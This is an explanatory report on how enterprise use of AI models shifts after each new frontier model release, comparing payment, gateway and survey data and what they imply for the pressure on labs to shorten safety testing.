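# How quickly enterprise usage follows each new frontier model release, and what that does to safety testing

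## How companies use frontier models, and how that use is counted

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available at the time. A few companies, usually called labs, train these models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and others in China. Businesses use the models to write software, answer customers and search documents. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) that by September 2026 businesses were spending on AI at a rate of $177 billion a year, up from $33 billion a year earlier.

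The labs replace their best models every few months. Before each release they test the new model for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and weak safeguards, which takes time. If customers move quickly to the newest model, a lab that tests for longer may lose business to one that releases earlier. Nobody has a full record of which company uses which model, so it is hard to establish whether customers behave this way.

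OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a new version of its top model. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, compared the figures then in circulation on who moved to Astra and how fast. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many labs' models, spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September. Ramp, a business card and bill payment company, published a chart of spending by model in which Astra overtook Fable. But Ramp's better-known index, published on 9 September, showed Anthropic ahead, with 43.8% of businesses paying Anthropic and 39.8% paying OpenAI.

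The index figures and the two charts mostly don't contradict each other, because the index figures were for August, before Astra went on sale, and counted customers, while the charts counted money. The units are also easy to confuse. 机器之心's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, presents what appears to be the same OpenRouter crossing as a change in shares of tokens, the short pieces of text that labs use to measure and bill usage.

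### Five routes to a model

The simplest way for a company to use frontier models is to buy a staff subscription, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for Work. Employees choose a model from a menu and can often use a new one on the day it is released, but only if it comes from the lab their employer already pays. If the subscription has a flat fee, switching models doesn't change the bill, so the switch doesn't appear in payment records.

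A company that builds its own software usually pays by the token to use a model through an API, the interface that lets its programs send requests to the model. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists that model at $10 per million input tokens (the text sent) and $50 per million output tokens (the text returned). Switching to a newer model from the same lab can take a one-line change to the model's name in the request. Switching to another lab usually requires a new account and contract, and often new instructions for the model and new checks.

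Large firms often buy the same access through a cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure marketplace. They can switch in a day between models that the cloud provider sells and their own compliance staff have approved. The provider receives the money first, which makes it harder for outsiders to trace it to a lab.

A gateway makes changing supplier almost as easy as changing version. OpenRouter is one, and the web-hosting company Vercel runs another. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 300 active models from over 60 providers on OpenRouter. All are available through the same connection, so a developer can switch to another provider's new model by changing one line of code.

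Finally, a company can buy a product that somebody else has built on a model, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or the coding tool Cursor. The product's maker picks the model and can switch thousands of customers to another one overnight without any decision on their part. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 large firms and found that 65% preferred AI products from established software suppliers where those existed. Buyers do not always know what they are running. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, meaning free for anyone to download and run.

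A company can technically switch models within a day through a subscription, an API or a gateway, but security and legal reviews can take much longer than the switch itself. In Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), 75% of decision-makers at companies with 5,000 or more employees called security and data handling very important in choosing a platform, and 73% said the same of legal and compliance requirements.

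### Three kinds of share

Adoption share is the percentage of businesses in a sample that pay a given lab any amount. Adoption shares can add up to more than 100% because one business may pay several labs. Token share is the percentage of all tokens that go to a given lab or model, and spend share is the percentage of all spending that goes to it.

An invented market of ten companies shows how far the three can diverge in a single month.

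| | Companies paying (of 10) | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Spending | Adoption share | Token share | Spend share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 8 | 10 billion | $2.80 | $28,000 | **80%** | 10% | 28% |
| Lab B | 3 | 30 billion | $2.00 | $60,000 | 30% | 30% | **60%** |
| Lab C | 2 | 60 billion | $0.20 | $12,000 | 20% | **60%** | 12% |

Each lab could truthfully advertise itself as the market leader. Suppose a company that uses both A and B moves 10 billion tokens of work from B to A the following month but keeps a small account with B. Lab A's revenue doubles to $56,000 and B's drops to $40,000, so A moves into first place in spending, while the adoption column stays the same.

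Shares of spending and tokens diverge in the same way in real data. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Anthropic received 61% of the spending on Vercel's gateway in June 2026 and handled 32% of the tokens, while open-weight models received under 4% of the spending and handled 29% of the tokens. Menlo's 2026 estimates for enterprises are similar, with open models at 4% of spending and 19% of usage.

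### Payment records

The Ramp AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses that use Ramp's cards or pay bills through it, up from about 30,000 when Ramp (2025) first described the method. Ramp counts a business as a lab's customer in any month that it pays the lab, however small the amount. Software identifies these payments from merchant names and line items on receipts and invoices.

Ramp's spending data don't rely on anyone's memory or interpretation, which is an advantage over a questionnaire. Ramp acknowledges that the data miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that they also miss AI features inside other software and how heavily a firm uses what it pays for. The data capture little of Google's adoption. Ramp's table of adoption by supplier has rows for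 Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but none for Google, perhaps because so many firms get Gemini free or bundled with other software.

Ramp's customers are also not typical US businesses. Ramp describes them as faster-growing and more tech-forward than average, and most are larger, although software startups make up less than a tenth of them. Very large companies that manage their spending through other suppliers are missing from the data.

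Adoption share counts a dentist with one subscription the same as a software company running thousands of automated agents, which is the biggest problem for anyone using it to study releases. In September 2026, the median paying firm spent $15.70 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $9,567.53. Ramp's lead economist estimates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and describes that 1% as highly correlated and made up mostly of venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). If those firms all moved their work to another lab but each kept one old subscription, most of the revenue would move with them and adoption share would barely change.

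Ramp has a second, smaller sample that avoids this problem. It comes from customers who connect their lab accounts to Ramp's Token Spend Management product, which imports their usage and bills. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes the data as daily and the firms as slightly more technical than those in the index. The sample records both tokens and dollars, which helps readers avoid the common mistake of taking cheaper tokens for departing customers. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, OpenAI's share of spending in this sample fell by 9.0 points but its share of tokens fell by only 3.1, while the average price of its tokens dropped by 42%.

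### Gateway traffic

OpenRouter logs the time, model and token count of every request, but not the text. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of the usage came from outside the United States, judging by billing address, and that role-play was unexpectedly popular alongside programming. OpenRouter's mix of users and uses is therefore quite different from that of, say, a bank's software department.

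OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's survey, says enterprises use about 2,900 trillion tokens a month on open models. If that is 19% of their total use, they use roughly 15,000 trillion tokens a month across all models. OpenRouter handled about 160 trillion tokens a week in autumn 2026, according to Menlo's figures. That is around 5% of the enterprise total when converted to a monthly rate, and less after subtracting hobbyists and users abroad.

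OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Comparisons over time need care because new customers arriving on that scale can shift a lab's share even if no existing customer changes model. Shares also depend on what is included in the total. When Google edged past Anthropic on OpenRouter at the end of November, its 51.5% was a share of spending on the two companies' models, not of all spending on the service, as Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) explains.

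Vercel's gateway carries tens of trillions of tokens a month, largely from live applications. In June 2026, 43% of those tokens came from consumer apps and 46% from business apps. Vercel calculates spending from list prices because many customers bring their own contracts with the labs, so its figures leave out negotiated discounts. It publishes percentages but not volumes, so a lab's share can fall while its traffic grows. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* is one of the few sources that separate the teams that use a model at all from those that send it most of their tokens. From mid-August to mid-November 2026, 15.8% of teams used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 6.9% had it as their main model.

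### Surveys, and who pays for them

Menlo's surveys supply many of the market shares that journalists quote, but their design has changed from one edition to the next. Menlo Ventures (2025) questioned 150 technical decision-makers between 30 June and 10 July 2025, at companies with 5,000 or more employees and at startups with at least $5 million in venture funding. They estimated how much of their AI work ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each application. Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) drew on about 500 US decision-makers and added Menlo's own model of the market. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the polling firm Morning Consult questioned about 400 decision-makers for the 2026 edition, between 8 and 26 September, who together controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending. Anthropic's successive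 scores of 32%, 40% and 55% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of work done and the other two are shares of money spent through APIs.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 senior executives for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), all at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. They call the respondents chief information officers, though the group includes vice-presidents and other senior executives. An outside vendor picked the respondents from its own database, not at random, and a16z warns that they may be ahead of the market in using AI. The survey left out AI coding startups, which are among the heaviest users of tokens.

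Both firms have invested in companies they measure. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* notes that the firm put $40 million into OpenRouter. a16z has invested in OpenAI and led a funding round in OpenRouter. Both disclose these stakes, but each found that the model developer it had backed was ahead. Menlo's figures for 2025 put Anthropic at 40% of enterprise API spending and OpenAI at 27%, while a16z's survey, published in January 2026, put OpenAI at about 56% of its respondents' spending on models.

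Much of that gap must come from the samples, since a16z excluded startups and surveyed only very large firms. a16z also cites a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, run by the data firm Yipit, with similar adoption rates: about 85% for OpenAI and 55% for Anthropic. But an investor's interests could affect whom it chooses to survey, so a figure from either investor deserves more trust when it is unfavorable to that investor's holdings.

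The companies with traffic and payment data have their own interests, though a log of requests is harder to bias than a sample. OpenRouter's investors include a growth fund of Alphabet, Google's parent company (OpenRouter, 2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* that the payments company Stripe confirmed in August 2026 that it was buying OpenRouter. Ramp lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among its data partners.

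Surveys not backed by a lab's investor do not settle how the labs rank. Morning Consult's July 2026 poll of 3,003 managers found that Microsoft Copilot ranked first at the largest companies, where it was approved or in use at 73%, compared with 20% for Anthropic's Claude. The poll asked about products, so it does not show which lab's models Copilot was running on.

The labs have the best usage records because they handle every request to their own servers. They publish little more than revenue totals, customer counts and the occasional token figure, usually at a launch or a funding round, and seldom break these down by model. Anthropic's stock market listing will bring regular accounts, but quarterly revenue for the whole company won't show how much came from one model's first two weeks.

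### How soon a change would show

Only the token data are quick enough to show how usage follows a release. Vercel's *AI Gateway Leaderboards* provide free downloads of daily shares since 1 October 2025, and Ramp's token-level sample is also daily. OpenRouter's weekly figures are nearly as good. With such data, Vercel could report how many requests Anthropic's Fable 5 received in its first four days on sale.

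Ramp publishes its monthly adoption index the following month, so a model released on 3 September first shows up in October, and only if it brought in new paying customers. Menlo and a16z run their surveys about once a year, so their results show the combined effect of several releases. More frequent surveys don't solve this problem if their samples are small. VentureBeat surveys enterprises every month about their main platform for AI agents, and the leader changed from Microsoft to Anthropic, back to Microsoft and then to OpenAI between spring and August 2026. Marshall links these changes to the changing sample. In August, 162 companies answered the question. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points on OpenAI's 33%, and VentureBeat's sample was not random.

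The most important bias in the fast sources here is that they cover the customers who can switch models most easily, namely developers on gateways and technical firms that already track their tokens. Some of the recorded usage is also only testing, since a team that compares an old and a new model on the same job generates tokens for both. A jump in the first two weeks on OpenRouter or Vercel is therefore better read as an upper bound on how fast large companies switch than as an estimate of their speed.

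## Upgrading to a newer model and switching to another supplier

A jump in a new model's usage can come from its maker's existing customers, from a rival's customers or from companies that have never paid for AI before. Some of these changes take no business from other labs, but headline writers often call them all switching.

A company upgrades when it moves to a newer model from the same supplier, and switches when it moves existing work to another supplier's model. It can also add a second supplier while keeping the first, or choose a supplier for the first time. It trades down when it moves work to a cheaper and usually less capable model, from the same supplier or a different one. The examples in this table are invented.

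| Move | Example | Adoption shares | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | A bank replaces Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 | No change | Anthropic keeps the customer, though the bill may change |
| Switch | A retailer moves its support chatbot from an OpenAI model to a Google one | Google's rises; OpenAI's falls only if the retailer closes its account | Google gains and OpenAI loses |
| Second supplier | A publisher keeps ChatGPT for its editors and buys Claude for its programmers | Anthropic's rises | Anthropic gains and OpenAI loses nothing at first |
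| First choice | A builder buys its first AI subscription, from OpenAI | OpenAI's rises | OpenAI gains |
| Trading down | An insurer moves routine letters from Claude Opus to the cheaper Claude Sonnet | No change | Anthropic earns less |

A lab that spends an extra month on safety tests loses little if its customers only upgrade between its own models, because they keep the old model for another month and then upgrade. It can lose more if customers are ready to switch suppliers, or if many companies are choosing their first supplier that month.

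### How often companies change models

Menlo's mid-2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers provides an early baseline. According to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025), a reprint of the firm's press release, 66% of teams had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier over the past year, 23% had changed nothing and 11% had switched suppliers.

The 11% amounts to 16 or 17 people, and even if the full sample were random, the margin of error would be about five points. The three categories add up to 100%, so a team that upgraded one application and switched supplier for another had to be counted in only one of them. No category covers a team that added a second supplier. Still, upgrades outnumbered switches by six to one, too wide a gap for sampling error to explain.

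The key findings of Menlo Ventures' November 2026 report include no matching figure. In a16z's survey of large firms, published in January 2026, Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its newest models, in production. Only 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 in production, and many were still using older models that worked well enough. But Sonnet 4.5 had been available since September 2025 and GPT-5.2 only since December, so the gap is weak evidence that Anthropic's customers upgrade faster.

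### What it takes to replace a model in production

Engineers can change the model's name in a minute, but an application that customers or employees already depend on has many other parts that they fitted to the old model. A customer's question may pass through separate steps that run a safety check, sort the request by type, rewrite the question as a search, write the answer and format it. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, points out that each step has its own prompt (its written instructions to the model). Engineers have to test every prompt again when the model changes.

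The surrounding code also needs answers in a fixed format. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial of several Claude versions on programming tasks. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python in one case, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. Either could break a program that passes the output straight to other software. All the models in the trial came from Anthropic, so a company can have these problems without switching supplier.

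Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and that work doesn't carry over when they replace the model. Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, says in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) that the company has changed the model in an application "many times". While it was still testing an agent internally that helps shoppers find and buy products, PayPal moved the agent to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it. Accuracy improved, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because each new model would need the same specialist work again.

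Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document storage company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. Engineers tailor their software to the first model, and the next one may just act differently. He thinks companies see the biggest differences when they change the harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls which tools it can use, and smaller ones when they switch between current frontier models. Box therefore tests models and harnesses in combination.

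VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees suggests that these experiences are common. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said this took at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model itself, including 36% who said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

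The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55% of the companies that replaced a model. The other 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the original model. That 45% is about a fifth of all respondents, since fewer than half had replaced a model.

The survey counted upgrades and switches together, so it can't show which is harder. It also didn't cover why companies replaced their models or whether they used a gateway. Like VentureBeat's other surveys, it had a fairly small, self-selected sample. But if replacing a model in a working application usually takes weeks, most of the usage a new model gains in its first few days must come from elsewhere, likely from trials, new projects, coding tools and chat subscriptions.

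Companies seem to get faster at changing models with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that Tursio, a software company, needed a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, but only a couple of weeks once it had a standard set of tests and a written guide.

### Upgrades that nobody chose

A company can also move to a new model without deciding to, for example when Microsoft changes the model inside Copilot or a lab changes the default in its chat menu. *AI Assurance* notes that suppliers sometimes update the models they host without publishing what they changed. In the trial described in *Test Before You Deploy*, database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, possibly because of such an update.

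Labs also retire old models, after which every request to them fails. Customers then have to edit their code to use another model, which would be a natural time to switch supplier. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines what developers did in that position. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The study matched 5,139 changes to official retirement notices, and two people checked a sample of 300 by hand.

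Only 8% of the changes that named a replacement went to another supplier. Another 16% added a second supplier alongside the first, and between 68% and 74% stayed with the lab that had retired the model. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to leave the lab than other developers.

Upgrading to a newer model from the same supplier was usually easy. Software that only sent prompts needed a median of six added lines of code, while fine-tuned applications needed nearly 700. These counts don't reflect testing time, although few developers seem to have tested much. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that old functions still work.

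An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, and the median delay across the matched changes was 39 days. Developers responded much earlier when they had more warning. About 89% of the moves off Anthropic's retired models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Many of the projects were small, and some may no longer have been in use, so businesses with paying customers probably react faster. Even so, the study found a large group of users who were far behind the newest model and moved only when a lab forced them to.

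A forced replacement can still lead a company to another supplier. Verint, which sells customer service center software, had built a question-answering system on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku that handled an average of 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of 11 possible replacements, run as Haiku approached retirement. All 11 had passed Verint's checks on privacy, bias, licensing, cost and regional availability.

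Verint tested the candidates on two public sets of questions and one of its own, and three people graded a sample of answers to check how reliable the automatic scoring was. Verint ruled out two OpenAI models because they couldn't reliably produce the format the product needed. Anthropic's newer Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most correct answers, but it cost more and wasn't available in three of the four non-US regions Verint compared. Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a cheaper open-weight model, for most of the work, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the system had to process files. Anthropic's decision to retire a model therefore led Verint to switch suppliers and use models that gave fewer correct answers than Anthropic's newer one.

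Rewriting the prompt mattered less than Verint's engineers had expected. The prompt they had written for Claude 3 Haiku worked well on the new models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. Most of the effort went into proving that a replacement model was good enough.

### Gaining share without taking customers

The labs' shares of enterprise usage have moved a lot even though few customers switch supplier, in large part because the market was growing quickly. In Menlo's 2025 survey, OpenAI's share had fallen to 25% from 50% in 2023, although only 11% of teams had switched supplier in the past year. Menlo estimated that enterprise spending on models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months.

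Suppose customers spend 60 units with supplier A and 40 with supplier B. The market then grows by 50 units, and B wins 73% of the new spending. B gains 36.5 units and reaches 76.5, while A gains 13.5 and reaches 73.5. B now leads with 51% of the market, even though no customer has switched and A is earning 22.5% more than before.

Axios' *The AI spending flip*, based on Ramp's customer data from early 2026, reports that Anthropic was receiving more than 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. Ten weeks earlier, the split with OpenAI had been even, and in early December 2025 it had been 60 to 40 in OpenAI's favor. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* similarly reports that Anthropic won about 70% of head-to-head contests for first-time buyers.

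First-time buyers have no old prompts to rewrite and no contract to end, so they can respond to a new release immediately. But Ramp's lead economist doubted that better models fully explained the swing. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Code, and he considered it roughly as good. He suggested that Anthropic had become fashionable, and pointed to a public backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense.

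First-time buyers were also too few to account for Anthropic's growth. In February 2026, the share of businesses on Ramp that paid for any AI rose by 0.8 points, from 46.8% to 47.6%, while Anthropic's adoption share rose by 4.9 points. Some businesses stop buying AI each month, so the number of new buyers was somewhat higher than the net rise. Even so, most of Anthropic's new customers were probably already paying another supplier for AI.

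Existing buyers have also driven the growth in spending. Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) reports that the share of enterprises paying for AI rose from 55% to 65% in Menlo's latest survey, while Menlo's estimate of total spending rose more than fivefold. The median respondent spent 2.2 times as much as the year before, but the average was 4.7 times, because a few companies increased their spending enormously. When one of these companies starts a new project, it can choose a model almost as freely as a first-time buyer.

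When the market grows this fast, a drop in a lab's share can exaggerate its losses or even hide a rise in its revenue. Menlo estimates that Google's share of enterprise API spending fell from 21% to 9% between 2025 and 2026. If API spending grew as fast as the whole market, Google's API revenue still more than doubled.

### Paying two suppliers

Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. The 8% looks too high, because the same article says that only 4% of businesses paid Anthropic at all a year earlier. If the 4% is right, the share paying both at least quadrupled.

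Ramp concluded, mainly from the 79% figure, that companies were adding Anthropic and not leaving OpenAI for it. It dismissed widespread switching because both labs lost about 4% of their business customers each month. Equal rates don't rule out switching, though, because OpenAI had about twice as many customers. Roughly 1.5% of all businesses would have cancelled OpenAI in January, compared with 0.7% for Anthropic. Even if all the businesses that left OpenAI had gone to Anthropic, they would have made up only about two-fifths of its new customers that month, so Ramp's conclusion still holds for most new customers.

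Some businesses did leave OpenAI that spring. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that OpenAI's adoption share fell from 36.8% in December to 32.3% in April. It also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another supplier, a term it doesn't define, and that 52% of businesses that used either lab used both. Some of these customers had therefore probably kept their old supplier.

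The overlap has kept growing. Kharazian reports that in October, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have been paying both labs.

Data from outside Ramp support this. Okta, whose software manages employees' logins, examined anonymized records from more than 20,000 organizations and found that most enterprise customers were using more than one AI platform by June 2026. Okta's count includes products such as Microsoft 365 and leaves out models that companies access through a gateway or cloud service. Among the large firms that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 81% were testing or using at least three model families. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%.

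Enterprises may pay a second supplier without moving much work to it. Marshall reports that in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 69% of the 75 enterprises using OpenAI's tools for building agents called them their main platform, compared with 38% of the 45 using Anthropic's. The survey covered only tools for agents, and both groups were small.

A company that has an account with a second supplier can switch more easily later because it has already signed the contract and completed its security review. It can move new projects and simpler tasks as soon as either lab releases a better model.

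### Trading down

Not every company wants the most capable model for every task. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* tracks the share of tokens that went to frontier models, then Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The share peaked at 53% in August 2026 and fell to 45% by early September, still above its level at the start of July. Cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra were gaining volume. Businesses told Ramp they had set company-wide defaults to reduce frontier model use because standard models performed well and cost less. Ramp had already warned of rising use of cheaper models and slow uptake of Claude Fable 5.

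Frontier models nevertheless accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before, according to Kharazian. If they also accounted for 45% of tokens, a frontier token would cost about 2.8 times as much as a standard one on average. This estimate is rough because the two shares come from different months, and between those months OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Ramp also counts as a frontier model.

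New work can change token shares on its own, as with the two suppliers above, so a falling frontier share doesn't prove that companies moved existing work to cheaper models. Customer service teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects such teams to rely on faster, cheaper models. If a company starts a support chatbot on Sonnet, the frontier share of its tokens falls even if its programmers use Opus as much as before.

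Smaller bills are just as ambiguous. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 41% between March and early September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68. Price cuts by the labs, moves to cheaper models and upgrades can all lower that average. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November at 20% below the price of the version it replaced, so a customer could upgrade and pay less for the same number of tokens.

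The largest savings come from open-weight models. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on Menlo's 2026 survey, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Open models' share of US enterprise tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Ramp, however, estimated that only 6.4% of its customers that spent money on AI used open models, and it attributed the growth of cheap usage mainly to the labs' own standard models.

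Companies can also switch to a cheaper model for part of a task. Adobe's marketing agent uses one to select the relevant background material, then sends the prompt to a larger model. Some gateways choose a model automatically for each request. Varun Talwar, co-founder of the gateway company Tetrate, said at a VentureBeat event that customers first try its automatic setting with one team and make it the default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

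## What usage did after releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

### Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025

Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025. The mid-sized version, Sonnet 4, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as earlier Sonnet models. Menlo's mid-2025 research found that within a month 45% of Anthropic's users were on Sonnet 4, while the share on Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83% to 16%.

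These users were upgrading, so OpenAI and Google lost nothing. Sonnet 3.5 lost more than Sonnet 4 gained, so some users must have gone to another Anthropic model, probably Sonnet 3.7, which had come out in February. Menlo's sample was small, and not everyone in it used Anthropic, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that switching took much less time than the weeks of engineering VentureBeat's respondents described, perhaps because many of Anthropic's customers were programmers who could pick the new model from a menu at no extra cost.

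### Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Anthropic followed on 24 November with Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25, a third of the price of the previous Opus. Menlo Ventures reports that agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the week after Opus 4.5's launch. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, so it uses far more tokens than a model answering a person's questions.

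The figure covers agents running on every lab's models, and some of the increase may have gone to Gemini 3. Most of the increase was probably new work, since changing the model in an existing application wouldn't normally triple its token use. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, credits Opus 4.5's ability to complete complex tasks with little supervision. But the price cut came on the same day as the model, which made long tasks affordable for more developers.

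The jump lasted, so it was more than a burst of trial use. Agent traffic overtook human traffic in early February, after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Agent traffic has since grown another 37-fold.

The number of paying customers changed more slowly. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reports that Anthropic's adoption share rose by 0.8 points in November and Google's by 0.7, while OpenAI's fell by a point to 34.8%. Most of that month came before either release. Ramp then recorded Anthropic's share rising from 16.7% in December to 19.5% in January. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that it had reached 34.4% by April. Opus 4.5 may have started this climb, but the growth spanned five months and several releases, so it can't all be credited to one model.

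Google's gain stopped early, with its adoption share flat at 4.5% in January, although Ramp's data cover little of Google's business use. On Vercel's gateway, Google had 21% of spending and nearly 40% of tokens in April 2026 (Vercel, 2026). By July its token share had fallen to 10.7% (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026).

Most of the token share that Google lost in July went to DeepSeek, largely in personal assistants and other consumer products. DeepSeek's cheapest model costs a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token. A good share of Google's gateway volume was work that customers were willing to give to the cheapest adequate model, whatever business Gemini 3 had brought in.

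### Fable 5's interrupted launch

Anthropic announced and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, published the same day). But *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) puts the launch in March, and Ramp's lead economist, writing in August, put it in July.

Fable 5 launched between March and July, not in either month. The US government made Anthropic withdraw the model within days of its launch, and access resumed on 1 July. The list of announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page has the launch, withdrawal and return in the same order. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per token peaked in March, before the launch, so Fable 5 can't have caused the peak.

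Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that this was double the price of Claude Opus 4.8. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic included the model in its subscriptions until 22 June and planned to charge separately for it after that. Because of the withdrawal, subscribers could not use the model for most of that two-week period.

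Anthropic later changed its plan and, from 20 July, included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium subscriptions, up to half of each subscription's usage limit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to competition from OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A month after the relaunch, Ramp published the first public figures on business use. Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. On 23 August, Hammond (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that this share had levelled off at about 11%.

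Hammond says the figures come from 70,000 companies, but Ramp says they come from its smaller, more technical token sample. Ramp therefore thinks Fable 5's real share was probably lower.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, with Sol as the flagship and Terra and Luna as cheaper versions. *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut Sol's price by 20% in August, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, which implies launch prices of $5 and $25. In Ramp's August figures, Sol accounted for 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models.

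Sol's share of spending on OpenAI's models was twice Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's, but Ramp estimates that Fable 5 brought in about 75% as much money as Sol in July. Both figures can be right if Ramp's customers were spending about one and a half times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's.

The same figures allow a rough comparison of prices. A Fable token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. A Sol token cost about 10% less than the average token from OpenAI's other models, so OpenAI's customers could upgrade to the flagship without paying more per token. Sol was OpenAI's most expensive main model by list price, but customers pay less when a model rereads text it has already processed, so heavy use of agents may have lowered Sol's average.

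OpenAI's revenue rose in the same weeks. Hammond reports that its annualized revenue (the latest monthly figure multiplied by 12) passed $40 billion, up 35% since the start of the quarter. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that enterprise revenue grew by 32% from June to July, according to Roytburg. At least among US businesses, most of the increase must have come from existing customers, because OpenAI's adoption share on Ramp rose by only 0.23 points in July, to 39.7%.

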